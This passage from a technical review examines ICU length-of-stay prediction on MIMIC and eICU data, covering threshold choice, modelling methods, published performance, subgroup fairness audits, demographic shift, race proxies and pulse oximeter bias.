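
The patients are the same in every row. As the threshold rises, the gap in percentage points halves, while the ratio between the two rates grows. A researcher could correctly report that the disparity shrinks at seven days or that it widens, depending on the measure used. A fairness result that gives only one of these measures, at one threshold, is therefore hard to interpret.

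The link between subgroup and long stay can even reverse when the threshold changes. If the stays in subgroup A are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.8, then A still has fewer long stays than B at 2.5 days (48% against 56%) but more at seven days (14% against 13%). A model that learned to associate B with long stays from the 2.5-day label would be wrong about the seven-day label, even though the patients were the same. Tests for demographic shift between two hospitals or datasets therefore need the same threshold in both.

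Real data show gaps of a similar size. Among Cheng and colleagues' COPD patients from MIMIC-IV, White patients made up 74.2% of those who stayed five days or less and 68.1% of those who stayed longer. This works out to 24% of White patients and 30% of all others having long stays. Kramer and Zimmerman's figures imply that about 21% of White and 24% of Black patients had prolonged stays. In MIMIC-IV as a whole, the medians for White and African-American patients differ by only 72 minutes. The focus on COPD may explain much of the contrast with Cheng and colleagues' results, but groups with similar medians can still have different rates of very long stays.

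### What a yes-or-no label loses

A threshold of 2.5 days gives opposite labels to patients who stay 59 and 61 hours, and the same label to patients who stay 61 hours and 40 days. Statisticians have long objected to this kind of cut. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help in treating patients, but argue that the same simplicity has drawbacks in research. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, a set of recommendations for pooling clinical trials, advises against splitting continuous outcomes at all, and calls it "nonsense" to treat people just above and just below a cut as different kinds of patient.

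*Checking assumptions*, a paper on how health researchers analyse sex and gender, reports that splitting one of two moderately correlated variables at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the median. The paper is about splitting a predictor, but correlation is symmetric, so splitting an outcome reduces power by the same amount.

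For a normally distributed outcome with a weak relation to the predictor, the share of information that remains after the split is approximately

φ(z)² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the prevalence, z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. At 50% prevalence this gives 64%, in line with the figure of 36% lost. At 25% it gives 54%, and at 8%, roughly the prevalence in Wang and colleagues' seven-day task, only 30%. If the logarithm of length of stay is close to normal, a seven-day label thus wastes more than two-thirds of what the recorded stays could teach a model about a weak predictor.

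This matters less when there is more data. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited*, a comment on a large study of blood sugar in pregnancy, points out that a big enough study keeps sufficient power even after a continuous variable is split into categories. The same is probably true of a model trained on all 66,000 or so suitable stays in MIMIC-IV, but much less likely to be true of one trained on a small subgroup of them.

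The usual defence of yes-or-no labels is that clinical decisions are also yes or no. The same comment describes these decisions as typically categorical. *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials* adds that clear thresholds help different clinicians reach the same decision from the same result. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, defends using clinical thresholds fixed in advance when a dataset is small, because a more flexible model may be unstable. This last argument is weak for MIMIC-IV, which has tens of thousands of stays, but it may apply to a study of a single rare disease.

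REMARK resolves most of the dispute by pointing out that categories are needed for making decisions but not for analysing data. A researcher can therefore model length of stay itself and apply the threshold only when someone has to make a decision. Training directly on a yes-or-no label can still make sense if one particular threshold matters. A classifier estimates the chance of passing that threshold without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, whereas a model of length of stay can be accurate for typical patients but wrong about the long tail.

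### Predicting the stay itself

The simplest alternative is regression on the logarithm of days. Bharti and colleagues trained a neural network this way, using the Huber loss, which gives very large errors less weight than squared error does. On the log scale, predicting two days for a four-day stay is as bad as predicting ten for a twenty-day stay, so the few extreme stays no longer dominate training.

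Converting the predictions back into days gives a figure closer to the patient's median stay than to the mean, but bed planning needs the mean. Subgroup A above has a median of 2.4 days and a mean of 3.3. A planner who adds up median predictions for 100 such patients expects 240 bed-days but will need about 330. A point prediction also doesn't give the chance of passing a given threshold unless the researcher models the spread around it.

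First-day data may not contain enough information for accurate regression. Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues cite a model that explained only 3.8% of the variation in ICU length of stay in MIMIC-III, while other studies in their review report 84% or more on the same database. Better algorithms are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so cohort differences and possible leakage are worth checking before anyone relies on the higher figures.

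Ordered bins are a compromise between a single threshold and a prediction in days. One study in the review used four bins, for stays of under 4 days, 4 to 7, 7 to 10, and over 10. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that statistical efficiency increases with the number of groups, so four bins lose less information than two. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for these bins, adding the last two gives a 20% chance of a stay over seven days. The same model can therefore be used for several decisions, as long as each threshold is the edge of a bin. The training method should take the order of the bins into account, since mistaking a three-day stay for a twelve-day one is worse than mistaking it for a five-day one.

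A time-to-event model estimates, for each day, the chance that a patient still in the unit will leave. Suppose a patient present at hour 24 has a 30% chance of leaving during day 2 and, if still there, a 25% chance during day 3 and a 20% chance during day 4. The chance of staying beyond two days is then 0.70, beyond three days 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53, and beyond four days 0.53 × 0.80 = 0.42. One model covers every threshold with estimates that are always consistent, whereas separately trained classifiers can give a patient a higher chance of staying over seven days than over three, which is impossible. A time-to-event model can also learn from patients who were still in the unit when data collection ended, and treat death as a competing event. It takes more work to build, and the researcher has to check its calibration at each threshold of interest.

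For bed planning, the most natural quantity to predict is the remaining stay, updated as new data arrive. *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction* (2020) predicts it from series of measurements in the eICU database and in 69,609 stays from MIMIC-IV. In their review, Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues give this model's typical error as 1.55 days in one place and 2.28 days in another, probably because the figures belong to different databases.

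Kramer and Zimmerman built a simpler model of this kind, which predicts on day 5 how much longer a patient will stay. In 11,903 later admissions, the average total stay was 11.99 days and the average prediction was 11.62. An older model that used only day-1 data was off by more than six days on average for the same patients. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because the comparison included only patients who were still there on day 5, and nobody knows on day 1 who those will be. Still, measurements from day 5, such as whether the patient was on a ventilator, accounted for most of the variation in the new model's predictions. The new model explained only 20% of the variation between individual patients, so it is much better suited to estimating total demand for beds than to predicting when a particular patient will leave.

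### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. Start from the decision. Write down who will act on the prediction, at what hour and how. If nothing in particular changes after a certain number of days, predict the remaining stay or the whole distribution and do without a label.

2. Define the label so that another researcher could reproduce it from the raw times. For example: "long means more than 60 hours from ICU admission to ICU discharge, without rounding; patients who die before hour 60 count as short." This settles the inequality, the units, the starting point and the treatment of deaths.

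3. Count the long stays before training, overall and in each subgroup. At 8% prevalence, the small "multiple" race group in MIMIC-IV would have only about five.

4. Fix the main threshold before looking at any model's results. Then repeat the analysis on the same cohort at several others, such as 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 7 days, and report prevalence, AUROC, precision and calibration for each. One study in the review by Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues used thresholds from one day up to seven. For subgroups, report the rate of long stays in each group at every threshold as well. If a disparity appears at 2.5 days and vanishes at four, readers need to see both results.

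## Training the model and checking it on the same kind of patients

Most published studies turn each patient's first day into one row of numbers, fit a standard algorithm to these rows, and test it on held-back patients from the same hospital. This in-distribution test is the easiest kind, yet published AUROCs still range from 0.72 to 0.98.

### From a day of records to a probability

The usual pipeline has five steps.

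1. Split the patients into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set.

2. Summarise the first day. Suppose staff measure a patient's lactate at hours 3, 9 and 20 and get 4.1, 3.2 and 2.3. The row then holds a mean of 3.2, a maximum of 4.1, a minimum of 2.3, a count of 3 and a slope of about −0.1 per hour. *Predicting ICU Length of Stay Using Engineered Temporal and Physiological Features* computes such summaries for each vital sign and laboratory test, along with measures of spread.

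3. Fill the gaps, for instance with the training median. Boosted trees can skip this step, because at each split they learn which branch suits patients with no value. The same paper describes using both methods, although after median filling the trees have no gaps left to handle.

4. Scale each column by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If maximum lactate has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a value of 4.1 becomes 1.0. Neural networks and penalised regression need this. Trees don't, because a split depends only on the order of the values.

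5. Fit the model and choose its settings on the validation set.

Logistic regression adds up the scaled inputs with one weight each and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

With invented weights of −0.4 for the constant, 0.5 for lactate and 0.9 for being on a ventilator, a ventilated patient with a scaled lactate of 1.0 gets a sum of 1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 73% probability of a long stay. The weights are easy to inspect, but a given lactate value adds the same amount to every patient's sum unless the researcher adds interaction terms by hand.

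Boosted trees find interactions between variables without having them specified in advance. The first small tree splits patients by a few yes-or-no questions, and each later tree corrects the errors that remain. The model adds only a fraction of each tree's correction. *Predicting ICU Length of Stay Using Engineered Temporal and Physiological Features* allows up to 400 trees and stops adding them once the validation error stops falling. Its model reached an AUROC of 0.777 for stays of at least 72 hours, on data that appear to come from many US hospitals.

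A recurrent network processes the measurements in order, without summarizing them first. It updates its internal numbers at each time step, so it can treat a lactate that rose from 2 to 4 differently from one that fell from 4 to 2. The usual version is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). *A Real-Time Signal-Based Wavelet Long Short-Term Memory Method* (Jiang, Li and Zhang, 2025) added a filter that removes noise from the vital signs first. Its model predicted length of stay in the eICU database with a smaller squared error than linear regression or a plain LSTM, but the filter reduced the error by only about 3%.

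### How the methods compare

Of the 33 studies that Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues reviewed, random forests did best in 14, logistic regression in 6 and deep neural networks in 6. These counts are weak evidence of which method is best, because the studies tried different sets of methods and a win by 0.001 counts as much as one by 0.1. The reviewers wanted to compare deep learning with older methods in a meta-analysis but found too few comparable AUROCs.

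No method predicts the exact number of days well. *LLM4EHR* (2026), which pretrains a model by matching clinical measurements to text descriptions of medical events, found that both pretrained and ordinary networks explained little of the variation in ICU stay. It cites an earlier MIMIC-IV study by Hempel and colleagues that explained 24% after removing outliers. Waiting another day doesn't solve the problem. In *ICare-DT* (2026), a forecasting study of ICU patients, boosted trees run at hour 48 predicted the remaining stay in MIMIC-IV with an average error of about 68 hours.

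### Pretrained models and language models

A pretrained health-record model learns from a whole hospital's records, typically by predicting which events come next. The researcher then trains a small classifier on the model's internal representation of each patient. Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026), in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, compared several such models on MIMIC-IV. In predicting stays of more than seven days, apparently counted over the whole hospital admission, boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.748 and two pretrained models reached 0.833 and 0.839.

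That is a large gain, but its size depends on how good the boosted trees were. *TWICE* compared its generative model with the strongest of several supervised baselines on 17 ICU prediction tasks, including length of stay. On patients from its home hospitals, the average AUROC was 0.830 for the generative model and 0.829 for the baseline. Pretraining probably helps most when a patient has a long history that first-day summaries leave out, although neither comparison tests this directly.

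General language models do much worse when they read the record as text without any training on the task. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested models on predicting hospital stays of over seven days, death and readmission in MIMIC-IV, and untrained language models scored far below trained ones on average. Their own system, which feeds a compressed version of the record into a language model and trains it on the outcomes, scored highest. Training it to also cite findings from the record before answering reduced unsupported findings and left the AUROC about the same, so the benefit is that a doctor can check the reasons.

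Language-model results also depend on how the label is defined. *MILM* (2026) classes a stay as "long" if the patient stayed at least 96 hours *or died*. A model can score well on that label by recognising dying patients, even if it is poor at predicting how long a patient will occupy a bed.

### Why published results differ so much

Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues pooled ten studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.90 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.912). They used the best model from each study, which they say reflects the "maximum demonstrated clinical potential". They advise treating the result as an upper bound because 25 of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias.

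The ten pooled studies also vary less than the literature as a whole, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.933. The reviewers say they left out the other 23 because those didn't report enough to estimate the variance of the AUROC. But their table includes intervals for a MIMIC-IV study with an AUROC of 0.72 (0.71 to 0.73) and a MIMIC-III study with 0.98 (0.953 to 1), both outside the pooled range. The narrow interval around 0.90 is therefore a poor guide to what a new model would achieve.

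Restricting the comparison to MIMIC removes differences between hospitals, but most of the spread remains. The table lists six ICU studies from the review and adds Kakadiaris. The sample size for Kakadiaris is calculated from its test set of 9,156 stays, which was a fifth of the data.

| Cohort | Sample size | Long stay | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, two admissions | 18,572 | 3 days or more | 0.72 |
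| MIMIC-IV, adults (Hempel and colleagues) | 41,473 | 4 days or more | 0.80 |
| MIMIC-IV, stays over 24 hours (Kakadiaris) | about 45,800 | 4 days or more | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-IV, diabetic ketoacidosis | 669 | 75 hours or more | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-III, first stays of at least 24 hours | 42,818 | 7 days or more | 0.88 |
| MIMIC-III, stays of at least 48 hours | 25,947 | 7 days or more | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-III, lung cancer | 52,423 | over 7 days | 0.98 |

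The label threshold is the only explanation that researchers have tested directly. *A Multimodal Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV Dataset* (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays and structured data from patients with acute kidney injury, and changed only the threshold. The AUROCs were 0.879 and 0.828 for stays over three days, and 0.705 and 0.783 for stays over seven days. In the MIMIC-Extract benchmark, however, the score rose slightly when the threshold went from three days to seven. So changing the threshold can affect the score substantially, but raising it doesn't reliably make the task easier or harder. The two networks also swapped rank between thresholds, which suggests that chance played a part.

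Hempel and colleagues got 0.80 and Kakadiaris got 0.86 using the same database and the same four-day label, so the threshold can't explain the gap. Hempel and colleagues dropped patients with incomplete records, whereas Kakadiaris kept them and added the drugs each patient received on the first day. Kakadiaris also split the data by stay, so one patient's stays can fall in both the training and the test set. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but nobody has rerun one study with the other's choices to check.

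Leakage is the most likely explanation for the highest scores. The lung cancer study reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 1.00, meaning the model made practically no mistakes. The study also created artificial long-stay patients by blending real ones. If the researchers did this before splitting the data, the test set would contain near-copies of training patients. The sample is also close in size to all adult admissions in MIMIC-III, which is far too many for lung cancer alone. None of this proves leakage, but the result shouldn't count as evidence of what first-day data can predict.

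Hooman and colleagues, whose full model had a perfect AUROC, also tested structured data and clinical notes separately. For stays of at least seven days, the AUROC was 0.76 with structured data alone, the same as in MIMIC-Extract, and 0.96 with notes alone. Notes contain information that a table of measurements lacks, such as a plan to operate. But a gap of 0.20 is large, and including notes written after hour 24 would produce the same pattern.

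Choosing the best of several models inflates the reported AUROC far more in small studies than in large ones. Suppose five models all have a true AUROC of 0.80. On a test set with 30 long and 70 short stays, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.05, and if the errors were independent, the best of the five would score 0.86 on average. On a test set the size of Kakadiaris's, the standard error is about 0.006 and the best would score 0.81. Models tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller in both cases. Four of the studies in the review had between 260 and 370 patients in total, and this choice could have added several hundredths to their AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, but not to those of the large MIMIC studies.

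An AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80 is a more sensible expectation than 0.90 for a model that uses only structured first-day data from MIMIC. A higher score may be real, but it is a reason to check the data split and the time stamp on every input.

Nearly all the models in the review were tested at the hospital that supplied their training data, so the similar pooled results for surgical and general ICUs (0.902 and 0.901) don't support the review's claim of "robust generalizability". They show only that models perform about equally well in both kinds of unit when tested at the hospital where they were trained.

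### Subgroup audits without a shift

A model can work less well for some patients even when the test set resembles the training set. Kakadiaris looked for this with boosted trees trained without data on race, sex or insurance. Across the test set, the model flagged 1,646 of 2,656 long stays (62%), and 75% of the stays it flagged were long. Its accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% for predicting that every stay would be short.

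The paper reports "consistent disparities" by race, but its tables don't support this. They give the share of long stays that the model flagged under three ways of handling missing values:

| Missing values | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Left missing | 57% | 57% |
| Replaced by the mean | 55% | 48% |
| Replaced by the median | 53% | 58% |

The first row shows no gap, and the gaps in the other two rows are in opposite directions. These tables include only 60 long stays for Black patients, so a figure of 57% has a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 69%. The largest difference by insurance, 69% for Medicaid against 55% for Medicare, is just as uncertain. The Medicaid group has 35 long stays, and the interval for the difference is about −3 to +30 percentage points.

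The subgroup tables cover 1,832 stays, exactly the number that a second 80/20 split of the test set would leave. If the test set was split again, the small subgroup numbers were avoidable, because using all 9,156 test stays would have given about 300 long stays among Black patients and an interval less than half as wide.

In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) audited a model more carefully, though it predicts death in hospital rather than length of stay. They reran a widely used MIMIC-III benchmark model, which uses 17 variables from the first 48 hours, and calculated discrimination and calibration for each subgroup with 95% intervals. The overall AUROC was 0.861, but at its decision cut-off the model identified only 25.5% of the patients who died. Its accuracy was 89.6%, only slightly higher than the 88.4% from predicting survival for everyone.

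The model ranked the risk of death clearly less accurately among Medicaid patients than among privately insured patients, although the two groups had similar death rates in the test set (8.5% and 8.3%). It also ranked risk less accurately among Black patients than among White patients. On average, it predicted a 10.4% risk of death when 11.6% of patients died, and it significantly underestimated the risk for Medicare patients while overestimating it for Hispanic patients. An audit that used only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed these calibration errors. When Röösli and colleagues retrained and tested the model on a second hospital database, it again ranked risk less accurately among Black and Medicaid patients than among others. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation, but the cause could still lie in the data, the model or the care that these patients receive.

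Editing a patient's record can test whether a model reacts to race itself, which comparing error rates doesn't show. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) used notes on 1,001 MIMIC-IV patients. They kept only what staff would have known at admission and changed one detail at a time, such as age, sex, race or heart rate, to produce 166,731 edited versions. Eight language models, none trained on the task, then sorted each patient into one of four equally common classes of ICU stay length, from 24–39 hours to over 112 hours.

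The eight models were barely better than guessing, which gives 25% accuracy. They averaged 29% on the full notes and 26% on short templates that listed only demographics and vital signs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. But boosted trees trained on the template data also reached only 29%, so age, sex, race and one set of vital signs evidently contain little information about length of stay.

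Changing the patient's age in the note had the largest demographic effect, with longer predicted stays for older patients. Changing sex or race had smaller average effects but moved up to 23% of predictions into another class. Where the effect of race was significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for White and Asian patients. The edits must have caused these differences, since nothing else in the note changed. However, a tiny shift in probability can change many predictions when a model is nearly guessing, because its predictions are close to the border between classes.

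Edits to vital signs moved the prediction in the expected direction 65% of the time on full notes and 81% on templates. The expected direction was always a longer stay for more abnormal values. This assumption is questionable, since very low blood pressure can also precede an early death and therefore a short stay.

The editing test and the error-rate test can give different results, so one cannot replace the other. Kakadiaris's model would pass any test that edits race, because race is not among its inputs, but it could still miss more long stays in one group than in another.

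### What a good in-distribution report contains

Only three of the 33 studies in the review reported calibration, although checking it takes little extra work. The first check compares the average predicted probability with the actual share of long stays, as Röösli and colleagues did for deaths. The second is the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope of 0.7 means the predictions are too extreme, so fewer than 90% of patients with a predicted probability of 90% have long stays. A plot of predicted probabilities against observed frequencies shows where the predictions are too high or too low.

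The report should also include a simple baseline, trained and tested on the same patients. For accuracy, the baseline can predict that every stay is short. For AUROC, it can be a logistic regression on age, ventilation and a severity score. The boosted trees in *DeVisE* show why a baseline is useful, because without them 26% would look like a failure of language models alone. If a recurrent network beats logistic regression by only 0.005, a hospital may reasonably prefer the regression.

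Subgroup results should include the number of long stays in each group and an interval for every figure. A group needs about 380 long stays for researchers to estimate the share that a model flags to within five percentage points. Researchers can calculate intervals by resampling patients from the test set with replacement at least a thousand times and recomputing the measure each time. They should resample patients rather than stays because two stays by the same person aren't independent. A claim that the model treats two groups differently needs an interval for the difference between them.

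## How a changed demographic mix makes the model fail

A model that does well on held-out patients from its own hospital can do worse at another hospital for two reasons. The new hospital may have more patients from a subgroup for which the model was always less accurate. Or the relationship between subgroup and outcome may differ, as when older patients stay longer than younger ones at one hospital but not at the other. Either change can lower average accuracy, but only a changed relationship makes the predictions for individual patients worse.

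### When only the mix changes

Suppose a model is right for 75% of patients in subgroup A and 65% of those in subgroup B. At the training hospital, 80% of patients belong to A, so the average accuracy is

0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 65% = 73%

At a new hospital, only 40% belong to A:

0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 65% = 69%

The model is as accurate within each subgroup as before, and its average accuracy drops by four points only because subgroup B now makes up more of the patients. A hospital that knows its own mix and the model's accuracy in each subgroup can calculate this drop in advance. If it then measures 62% accuracy instead of the expected 69%, the changed mix explains four of the eleven lost points, and the other seven have some other cause.

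AUROC doesn't average this way, because it also counts pairs with one patient from each subgroup. If B has more long stays and the model gives B's patients higher probabilities, many of these mixed pairs are easy to rank. Mixed pairs are most common when the subgroups are about the same size. The overall AUROC can therefore rise or fall with the mix while the AUROC within each subgroup stays the same.

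Calibration can change with the mix too. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) compared actual hospital deaths in MIMIC-III with those predicted by a severity score based on ten first-day variables. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.95 for Asian patients, 0.81 for White patients, 0.68 for Black patients and 0.64 for Hispanic patients. The score predicted too many deaths in every group, but the excess was largest for Black and Hispanic patients. AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in all four groups, so it did not show this difference in calibration.

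Two hospitals whose patients have the same average predicted risk can have different overall ratios because their demographic mix differs. The ratio is 0.78 if 80% of patients are White and 20% are Black, but 0.73 if 40% are White and 60% are Black. A manager could easily credit the second hospital with better care, a mistake that Sarkar and colleagues warn about. They doubt that Black and Hispanic patients received better care. One explanation they suggest for the lower ratios is that the score assumes everyone starts from the same baseline. A patient with long-standing kidney disease has abnormal blood results even when not acutely ill, so an abnormal result on admission may reflect a smaller recent change than it would in other patients.

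In practice, one demographic characteristic seldom changes alone. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used emergency visits from MIMIC-IV and from a second, mostly paediatric cohort. Hispanic patients made up 10.0% of the first cohort and 30.6% of the second, but the average age was also 53 in the first and 8 in the second, and 29.5% of visits ended in admission in the first compared with 16.3% in the second. A difference in model performance between these cohorts therefore could not be attributed to ethnicity alone.

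### When the link reverses

*Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* gives diabetes as an example of a disease whose link to body mass index differs between populations. In the United States, diabetes is associated with a high body mass index, but in India and Taiwan it is also common among people with a low or average index. A model that learned to recognise diabetes mainly by weight would miss many cases in those two places.

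Bayes' rule shows how much damage such a change can do. Suppose that half of all stays are long and that the model has two inputs:

- A clinical sign, such as being on a ventilator, points to the correct label 70% of the time.
- Subgroup membership matches the label 80% of the time in the training data. That is, 80% of long-stay patients belong to subgroup B and 80% of short-stay patients belong to subgroup A.

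The two inputs are independent given the label, so among long-stay patients the sign is equally common in A and B. Each input then adds or subtracts a fixed amount on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance:

- clinical sign: ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85
- subgroup: ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

When the subgroup and the sign point to different predictions, the subgroup outweighs the sign. A patient in B without the sign has log-odds of −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54, which is a 63% chance of a long stay. With a decision cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts a long stay for everyone in B and nobody in A, whether or not they have the sign.

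Suppose that at a new hospital the link reverses, so that 80% of long-stay patients belong to A and 80% of short-stay patients belong to B. The clinical sign still predicts length of stay as well as before.

| Patient | Predicted chance of a long stay | Actual chance after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| In B, with the sign | 90% | 37% |
| In B, without the sign | 63% | 10% |
| In A, with the sign | 37% | 90% |
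| In A, without the sign | 10% | 63% |

The model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, and its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A model that used only the clinical sign would be 70% accurate at both hospitals. The model that uses the subgroup would still do better on an in-distribution test, because it is more accurate at the training hospital.

A complete reversal is an extreme case. The model predicts from the subgroup alone, so its accuracy equals the share of patients whose subgroup matches their label. If that share falls from 80% to 75%, the model is still more accurate than the clinical sign. At 70% the two are equally accurate, and if the subgroup and the label are no longer linked, the model is right half the time.

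The links in real ICU data are also much weaker than this one. In the COPD cohort of Cheng and colleagues, 24% of White patients and 30% of all others had long stays. The gap is 0.31 on the log-odds scale, compared with 2.77 between A and B. If this link reversed, a model that predicted from race alone would be off by six percentage points in each group. The reversed-race experiment on MIMIC creates a much stronger link through how it splits patients between the training and test sets.

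### Deleting the race column

Removing race from the inputs as a precaution can fail because other features often encode the same attribute, according to *AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026), which calls this approach "fairness through unawareness."

The Bayes example shows how. Suppose the model no longer has the subgroup as an input but has a proxy, perhaps a combination of insurance and language, that identifies it correctly for 90% of patients. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to length of stay, it matches the training label in

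0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases. This is still more than the clinical sign's 70%, so the model follows the proxy. Its accuracy is 74% in training and 26% after the reversal. *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* cites a similar constructed example, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 40% although the nuisance variable is not an input.

Even basic vital signs contain some information about race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tried to predict recorded race or ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation in the first 24 hours. They matched patients in the eICU database on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, which left 844 Black and 844 White patients for the main comparison. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on summaries of the measurements.

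The tuned boosted trees distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.74, Hispanic from Black patients with 0.74, and Hispanic from White patients with 0.67. Black and White patients remained distinguishable after exact matching on age (AUROC 0.78).

Much of this information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. The AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, but fell to 0.60 when Velichkovska and colleagues replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measurements from arterial blood. How often staff took the measurements was only weakly predictive (AUROC 0.57).

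These figures come from an unusual sample. Patients needed both arterial and non-invasive measurements to qualify, and only 10,763 of about 200,000 admissions met all the criteria. Velichkovska and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons doctors inserted an arterial line may differ by race.

In *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024) used 108 series of laboratory results, vital signs and treatments from MIMIC-IV to distinguish Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.833.

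They also trained networks to predict death or organ failure without race as an input, then tried to recover race from the networks' internal layers, with an AUROC that reached 0.810. On eICU patients, without retraining, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77, so the signal isn't limited to one Boston hospital.

This does not prove that the networks used race in their predictions, because an internal layer can retain information that doesn't affect the output. When Liao and colleagues added race, sex, age and 15 chronic conditions as inputs to a model of organ failure, its error did not improve. They take this as evidence that the time series already contained the information, but the result would be the same if race were of no use for the task.

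The Bayes example gives a rough idea of how much proxies of this quality matter. An AUROC of 0.74 means classifying about two in three patients correctly when the groups are equal in size, and 0.83 means roughly three in four. A proxy that is right for two in three patients would match the training label 60% of the time. The clinical sign would still determine whom the model flags, so accuracy would stay at 70% after a reversal. But the predicted probabilities would be wrong, because a patient who has the sign but whose proxy points to a short stay would get a 61% predicted chance of a long stay when the true chance had become 78%.

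The model would rely on the proxy over the sign only if the proxy were right for more than 83% of patients. So deleting race helps in this example, but a hospital that then checks only accuracy could miss the remaining damage to calibration.

### Measurements that differ between subgroups

Oximeter readings reveal race, and they are also less accurate for some patients, so two patients with the same reading can be in different conditions. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) compared five fingertip models with arterial blood samples from 903 patients in 24 English ICUs. They measured skin tone with an optical instrument, whereas many earlier studies used race or ethnicity as a proxy.

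Depending on the device, saturation readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Even a difference this small matters close to a clinical cut-off. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin.

The National Health Service had supplied these devices for home use, and the study did not test the monitors used in ICUs. But the problem also appears in US hospital records. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* examined COVID-19 patients with paired readings and found that 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients had a true saturation below 88% at least once while the oximeter showed 92% to 96%.

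A length-of-stay model treats two patients with an oximeter reading of 95% as having the same oxygen level, even if one has much less oxygen in the blood. Oximeters overestimate oxygen more often in patients with darker skin, so if low oxygen is associated with longer stays, the model will tend to underestimate these patients' stays. The size of this error can change when a hospital buys different oximeters, even if its patients do not change.

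Laboratory tests raise a different problem because staff choose whom to test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, point out that models often learn from the available test results, so unequal testing can bias them. To measure racial differences in testing, they matched Black and White emergency patients at two US teaching hospitals on age, sex, main complaint and triage score.

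Abu Hussein and colleagues examined lactate testing among 15,601 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. After adjustment for severity and other factors, Black patients had slightly higher odds than White patients of being tested on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 95% interval 1.06 to 1.34). Asian and Hispanic patients did not differ clearly from White patients. These results should be read with some caution because the paper's table of patient characteristics shows no missing first-day lactate values, which is hard to reconcile with an analysis of who was tested.

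The differences in repeat testing were larger, but race was not the main one. Women had tests 6% less often than men, and privately insured patients had them 7% more often than others. Patients with planned admissions had them 70% more often. (The paper's discussion gives the opposite direction for insurance and planned admission, but its results table is clear.)

In total, 20.0% of White patients and 11.1% of non-White patients had planned admissions. A model that uses the number of lactate tests therefore gets some information about race through the type of admission, even if doctors treat patients of every race identically. This link would disappear at a hospital with no planned surgery.

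### Why the link differs between hospitals

Race and insurance are related to length of stay indirectly, through how patients reach the hospital, what is wrong with them and where they can go afterwards, and all of these vary from place to place. Most of the evidence concerns whole hospital stays. The effect on ICU stays is less direct, but a patient who can't leave a ward occupies a bed that someone in the ICU may be waiting for.

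Even the direction of the link between race and length of stay varies between studies. In *Hospital length of stay among COVID-19-positive patients*, White patients stayed longer than others. In *Do Race, Insurance Status, and Income Factors Impact Pathologic Fracture Presentation* (2025), a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the bones, Black and Hispanic patients stayed longer. The two studies differ in disease as well as population, so they can't show how the link would differ between hospitals with similar patients. But a model trained on one of these groups would apply the link in the wrong direction to the other.

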